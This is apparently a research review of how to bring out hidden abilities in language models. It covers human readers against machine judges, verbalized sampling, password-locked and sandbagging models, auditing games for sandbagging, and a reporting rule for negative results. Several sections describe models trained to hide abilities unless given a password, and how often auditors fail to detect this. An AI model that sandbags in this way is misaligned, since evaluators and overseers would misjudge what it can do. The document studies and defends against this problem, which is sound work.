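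| Comparison | Readers | Machine judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, normal effort | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, high effort | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 against DeepSeek V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the readers' overall preferences differed clearly from an even split. The readers also disagreed with each other almost as much as if they had chosen at random. Individual readers picked the reasoning model between 37% and 80% of the time, compared with 98% for the judges.

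The researchers had built these judges to match human ratings of an earlier set of stories, and on that set the judges' scores correlated fairly well with the human ratings (0.64). But the earlier stories differed much more in quality, so a judge could do well by telling good stories from bad ones. The new stories were close in quality, and the judges scored the reasoning models only 0.41 points higher on average on a five-point scale. They favored those models so consistently, however, that the reasoning models won almost every pair.

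Li and colleagues' pass mark could magnify a small bias in the same way. If many unguided answers fall just short of Claude's, a slight preference for the guided style would let many of them pass once written in that style. GPT-4.1 was not among the judges of the stories, so nobody knows whether it has this bias.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Creative work is also difficult to assess because one good story reveals little about the range a model can write. Chat models tend to repeat themselves, a problem known as *mode collapse*. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". A plain request repeatedly produced stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. They then asked for five responses at once, each with its probability. The new stories included a friend's curt email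 about moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to the people whose ratings shape chat models. They argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, so that

reward = true quality + α × log p

where p is the probability that the base model, the model before chat training, gives the text. Among equally good answers, training then changes each probability p in proportion to p^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, the trained model tells them with probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%.

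Zhang and colleagues tested for the preference using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had found equally correct. The more probable response tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so some of this apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

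According to Zhang and colleagues, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when asked for jokes with their probabilities, it gives something closer to the base model's full range. This second kind of request, called verbalized sampling, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, with larger gains in larger models. They measured diversity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the differences between the lists.

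The clearest evidence of recovery comes from poems by Tulu 3 70B, an open model whose base model, Llama 3.1 70B, is also public. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. After training on human preferences, the model's diversity was 10.8% with a plain request and 30.3% with verbalized sampling, so verbalized sampling recovered 56% of the gap. The base model is only a rough reference because some of its variety may come from bad poems.

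Human raters scored how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response | List of responses | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in diversity for jokes, but for stories nearly all of it came from asking the model to state probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to each question, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for many answers and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

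The human raters judged diversity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. By its scores, the basic method roughly maintained the quality of poems, with some loss that was greater in smaller models. Adding a chain of thought or spreading the requests over several turns improved quality in larger models. The diversity result is more secure than the quality result because machine judges can differ widely from human readers on stories.

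### Whether reasoning widens or narrows creative work

Reasoning is a less dependable way to get variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its stages of training. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in the first stage, when it learned from examples written by just two other models. Switching off its reasoning at answering time helped slightly with stories, raising one diversity score by 0.046 from 0.20, about 14% of the gap to the base model's 0.54. It didn't restore diversity on other tasks.

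Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off reasoning didn't solve the problem. They conclude more broadly that nothing done at answering time can solve it by itself, which their experiment doesn't establish. They didn't test asking for several answers at once, which worked for Zhang and colleagues.

Turning reasoning on has had mixed effects. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen3's stories slightly more alike, while the thinking version of OLMo 3.1 wrote slightly more varied stories than the ordinary version. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), ten models filled in missing parts of stories, and asking for reasoning improved the average quality only a little. The kind of reasoning mattered more. With a chain of thought, 64.0% of the completions were rated highly, compared with 54.9% when the models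 were told to consider counterfactuals, or how events might have gone differently.

Studies disagree most about how thinking affects research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted ideas by the kind of opportunity they pursued. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that set out to bridge existing work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between its mix of ideas and the human mix grew from 0.38 to 0.59. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction, though its share of bridging ideas rose by only 7 percentage points. But *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that extended thinking substantially raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for scientific creativity, and that scores generally rose with the amount of reasoning a model used.

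These two findings may be compatible, because one study measured the variety within a set of ideas and the other scored models for creativity. Thinking could improve each idea a model produces and still lead it to the same kind of idea every time. The studies used different models and tasks, so a direct test would have one model produce many ideas with thinking on and off, and have human experts rate the quality of each idea and the variety of the set.

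## Models known to hold a hidden ability

Many of the failures described so far could be taken to mean that the model lacks an ability, because no prompt researchers tried brought it out. Researchers can't check this inference on an ordinary model, but they can check it on one they have built to have an ability without showing it.

Researchers train a model to do a task well only under a certain condition, such as when a specific phrase appears in the prompt, and badly otherwise. The score under that condition shows what the model can do. They then leave the phrase out and measure how much of the lost score other methods recover. Suppose the model scores 70% with the phrase and 30% without it, and adding solved examples to the prompt raises the 30% to 40%. The examples have recovered a quarter of the gap, but an evaluator who didn't know about the phrase might report 40% as the model's limit.

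### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this test in 2024. Their *password-locked* models answered well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, explaining the mistake in some code, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence.

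The study provides little evidence about prompting. On MMLU, the prompt always included a correctly solved question, but the locked model still did badly because it had been trained to underperform despite the example. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt are sometimes not enough to recover a hidden ability. They also warn that their models are a poor test of prompting in general, since they made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts.

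When the answer was a long text, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise. Models trained instead on answers from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it but often stayed far below their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations were used.

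Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise correct answers, but it can strengthen a correct answer only if the model occasionally produces one. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but much less in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely solved anything. An evaluator who saw only the mathematics result could easily have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

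### No single method wins everywhere

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting more directly in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), comparing ordinary password-locked models with a harder kind whose internal activations also differed when the password was missing. Prompting could bring out the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but in programming, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind. So even if prompting recovers a model's hidden ability on one type of task, its failure on another type may not mean the model lacks the ability.

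*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared elicitation methods on the models from *The Elicitation Game* and on ordinary models that a prompt had told to answer wrongly. The table shows some of the percentages of correct answers. The fine-tuning column gives averages over five runs of a method that trains a small set of added weights using four demonstrations. The question sets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

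| Model | Five solved examples | First words of the reply supplied | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, told to underperform | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, told to underperform | 73.0 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to underperform | 20.0 | 27.8 | 74.5 |
| Mistral base model, password-locked | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 |
| Mistral chat model, password-locked | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 |
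| Mistral base model, harder kind | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 |
| Mistral chat model, harder kind | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 |

Each method is best in at least one row. Solved examples raised Qwen3's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral 24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who tried only examples would have judged Qwen3 correctly but badly underestimated Mistral 24B. Using only fine-tuning would have led them to underestimate both password-locked models.

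The table slightly understates how well fine-tuning can work, because four demonstrations are very few for multiple-choice questions, on which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds. Results also varied widely between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3's weights, the model averaged 63.6% on the same questions, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. A single poor run could have been mistaken for proof that the model had no hidden ability.

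Other methods act on the model's internal activity. Niyigaba and colleagues adjusted selected attention heads, and on average this beat ordinary fine-tuning in most of their comparisons. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes another method, tested on five kinds of model. Both methods need a condition in which the model already does better, to compare with the one in which it does badly. When the failure is natural, the evaluator may be unable to find that better condition.

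### Searching without knowing what is there

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew there was an ability to recover. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team had to identify which models were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during an evaluation, without being told. Another team had prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a password was present. The other three did not sandbag, but models of either kind could have distracting habits such as switching languages.

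The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, partly because it relied too much on transcripts and prompting. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

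Training was much better at restoring performance than at detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But training sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so a gain after training doesn't show that a model had been holding back. Training on tests where the model was already doing its best didn't help, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found little benefit from demonstrations in subjects where they hadn't trained the model to underperform.

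### An opening word that works like a password

The same question arises with reasoning models, even though no one has deliberately hidden an ability in them. A base model often does badly at mathematics, and reinforcement learning makes it much better. Either the training taught the model to reason, or it already had the ability and ordinary prompts didn't bring it out.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that a short cue with no mathematics and no instruction to reason can be enough to bring out a hidden ability. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of a set of competition problems. When the researchers made its reply begin with a paragraph break and the word "Okay", it solved 78%, slightly more than the 75% solved by a version trained with reinforcement learning. With "Okay" alone, the base model solved 75%.

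The effect doesn't carry over to every model. With the same "Okay" opening, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.5% to only 2.0%. The 0.5% seriously underestimated the model's ability, since 94% of its replies to the bare prompt contained no answer that the grading software could extract. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7%, and adding the "Okay" opening to the examples lowered this to 15.3%.

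A more systematic search would not necessarily have found the best opening. Wang and colleagues ran an automated search for Olmo, in which another language model proposed revisions and the correct answers served as feedback. The search produced a sensible sentence about analysing the problem carefully, which scored 67%, a large improvement but 11 points below the two-token opening. Ten openings chosen partly or wholly at random scored between 27% and 47%, so an arbitrary change was not enough to match either result.

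The explanation is that "Okay" begins 83% of the machine-written examples of reasoning in Olmo's training data. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for one stage of training and reran that stage. With a paragraph break and "Chicken" as the opening, the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step" (17% against 15%). The best prompt for a model can therefore depend on chance wording in its training data, which can't be guessed from the task.

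Repeated sampling would have revealed much of what the plain prompt missed. With 16 attempts per problem, Olmo solved 94.0% of the problems at least once without the special opening and only slightly more, 95.4%, with it. Repeated sampling was less effective on a harder set of 30 problems, where Qwen3-14B solved 38% within 16 attempts without its best opening and 62% with it.

### Whether reasoning training adds anything new

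*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yang Yue and colleagues, is the best-known argument that base models already have the reasoning ability they show after reinforcement learning. The trained models do better on a single attempt, but the base models overtake them when both get tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

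Lucky guesses could produce this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On school arithmetic, the base model solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They also studied *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if distillation teaches something new.

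In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, the trained model they examined outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A small language model judged the reasoning, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand.

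They support this with a theorem. Reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, but sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so on average the training makes sound reasoning more common. For example, if 20% of a model's attempts are soundly reasoned, and sound attempts are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time, then 26% of all attempts are right. Sound attempts are therefore 64 percentage points more accurate than average, and unsound ones 16 points less accurate. But the theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies to a model that already reasons soundly some of the time.

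Others argue that training can combine old skills into new ones. In experiments from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model that could already do the separate steps learned to link them into solutions it hadn't produced before. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, but it may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

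All of this evidence comes from tasks such as mathematics and programming, so it doesn't show that a base model has other unused abilities, such as working out what people believe. But testing a model with only a few prompts can greatly underestimate its abilities. An evaluator who gave Olmo one attempt at each problem with the plain prompt would have missed nearly half of what it could do without any change to its weights.

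### How far artificial failures resemble natural ones

A locked model's ability is probably easier to recover than an ordinary model's. Its developers trained it to do the task well under one condition, so the good behaviour is complete and easy to elicit. A natural ability may be partial, or it may depend on the context in a more complicated way. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about innocent failures than about deliberate hiding. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their success with a single demonstration.

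Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some very small models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, though still only a small number. An ordinary model's failures also arise during its original training, so these results may be the better guide to how much fine-tuning it would take to correct them.

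Some natural failures resemble those of locked models. Olmo's "Okay" works much like an unintended password, and models can store facts that they can't recall when they answer directly. But a model that loses track of a long series of swaps has no counterpart among locked models, because it needs written steps rather than the right phrase. No one has reported a locked model for false beliefs, advice or stories either, so recovering a hidden ability to answer exam questions is only indirect evidence about those tasks.

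### What a failed search supports

These experiments suggest a rule for reporting a negative result: state which methods failed, and claim only what those failures make unlikely.

| What failed | What this counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question, asked once | The model does the task reliably by default | Nearly everything else |
| Several different kinds of prompt, with and without written reasoning | Someone using similar prompts would see the ability | A prompt that nobody tried, like Olmo's opening |
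| Solved examples of the same task | The model had only misunderstood the task or the answer format | The model needs other examples, or training has taught it to disregard them |
| Many samples of each answer | The model succeeds more often than a stated rate with that prompt | It succeeds more often with another prompt |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same task, in several runs | Brief training would bring the ability out | It needs more or better demonstrations |

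For sampling, the stated rate can be calculated from the number of failures. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a question, its chance of success on each attempt is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% after a hundred failures and 0.3% after a thousand. For multiple-choice questions, the report should instead give the share that the model answers correctly in most attempts.

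A failure in a later row does not make the tests in earlier rows unnecessary. Solved examples recovered more than fine-tuning did in the password-locked Mistral models, so an evaluator should try both. The conclusion that a model lacks an ability gets stronger as more methods of different kinds fail to recover it. It also gets stronger if the same methods succeed on a similar task in a locked model of similar size, because this shows that they could have found a hidden ability.

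By this rule, the low scores on DynToM, the test of changing beliefs, are evidence only that the small models cannot reliably answer such questions immediately, even after solved examples or brief weight updates.

Published protocols cover many of the same points. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tells the institute's researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the material used for elicitation, and report both positive and negative results. It also tells them to fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help, including chains of thought. Llama's missing answers show why fixing such failures matters. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's guidance for outside evaluators, also makes elicitation experiments part of designing an evaluation.

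The AISI protocol differs from the rule in two respects. First, its examples of elicitation include access to a Python interpreter and the internet, because AISI wants to know what people could do with a model. A report on what the model can do by itself should list results with tools separately. Second, the examples include generating several answers and choosing the best, but not fine-tuning, which was the most dependable way to restore performance in the auditing game. Outside evaluators of commercial models often lack the access that fine-tuning requires. Without it, they can report that they found no prompt that worked, but they have much weaker grounds for saying that the ability is absent.
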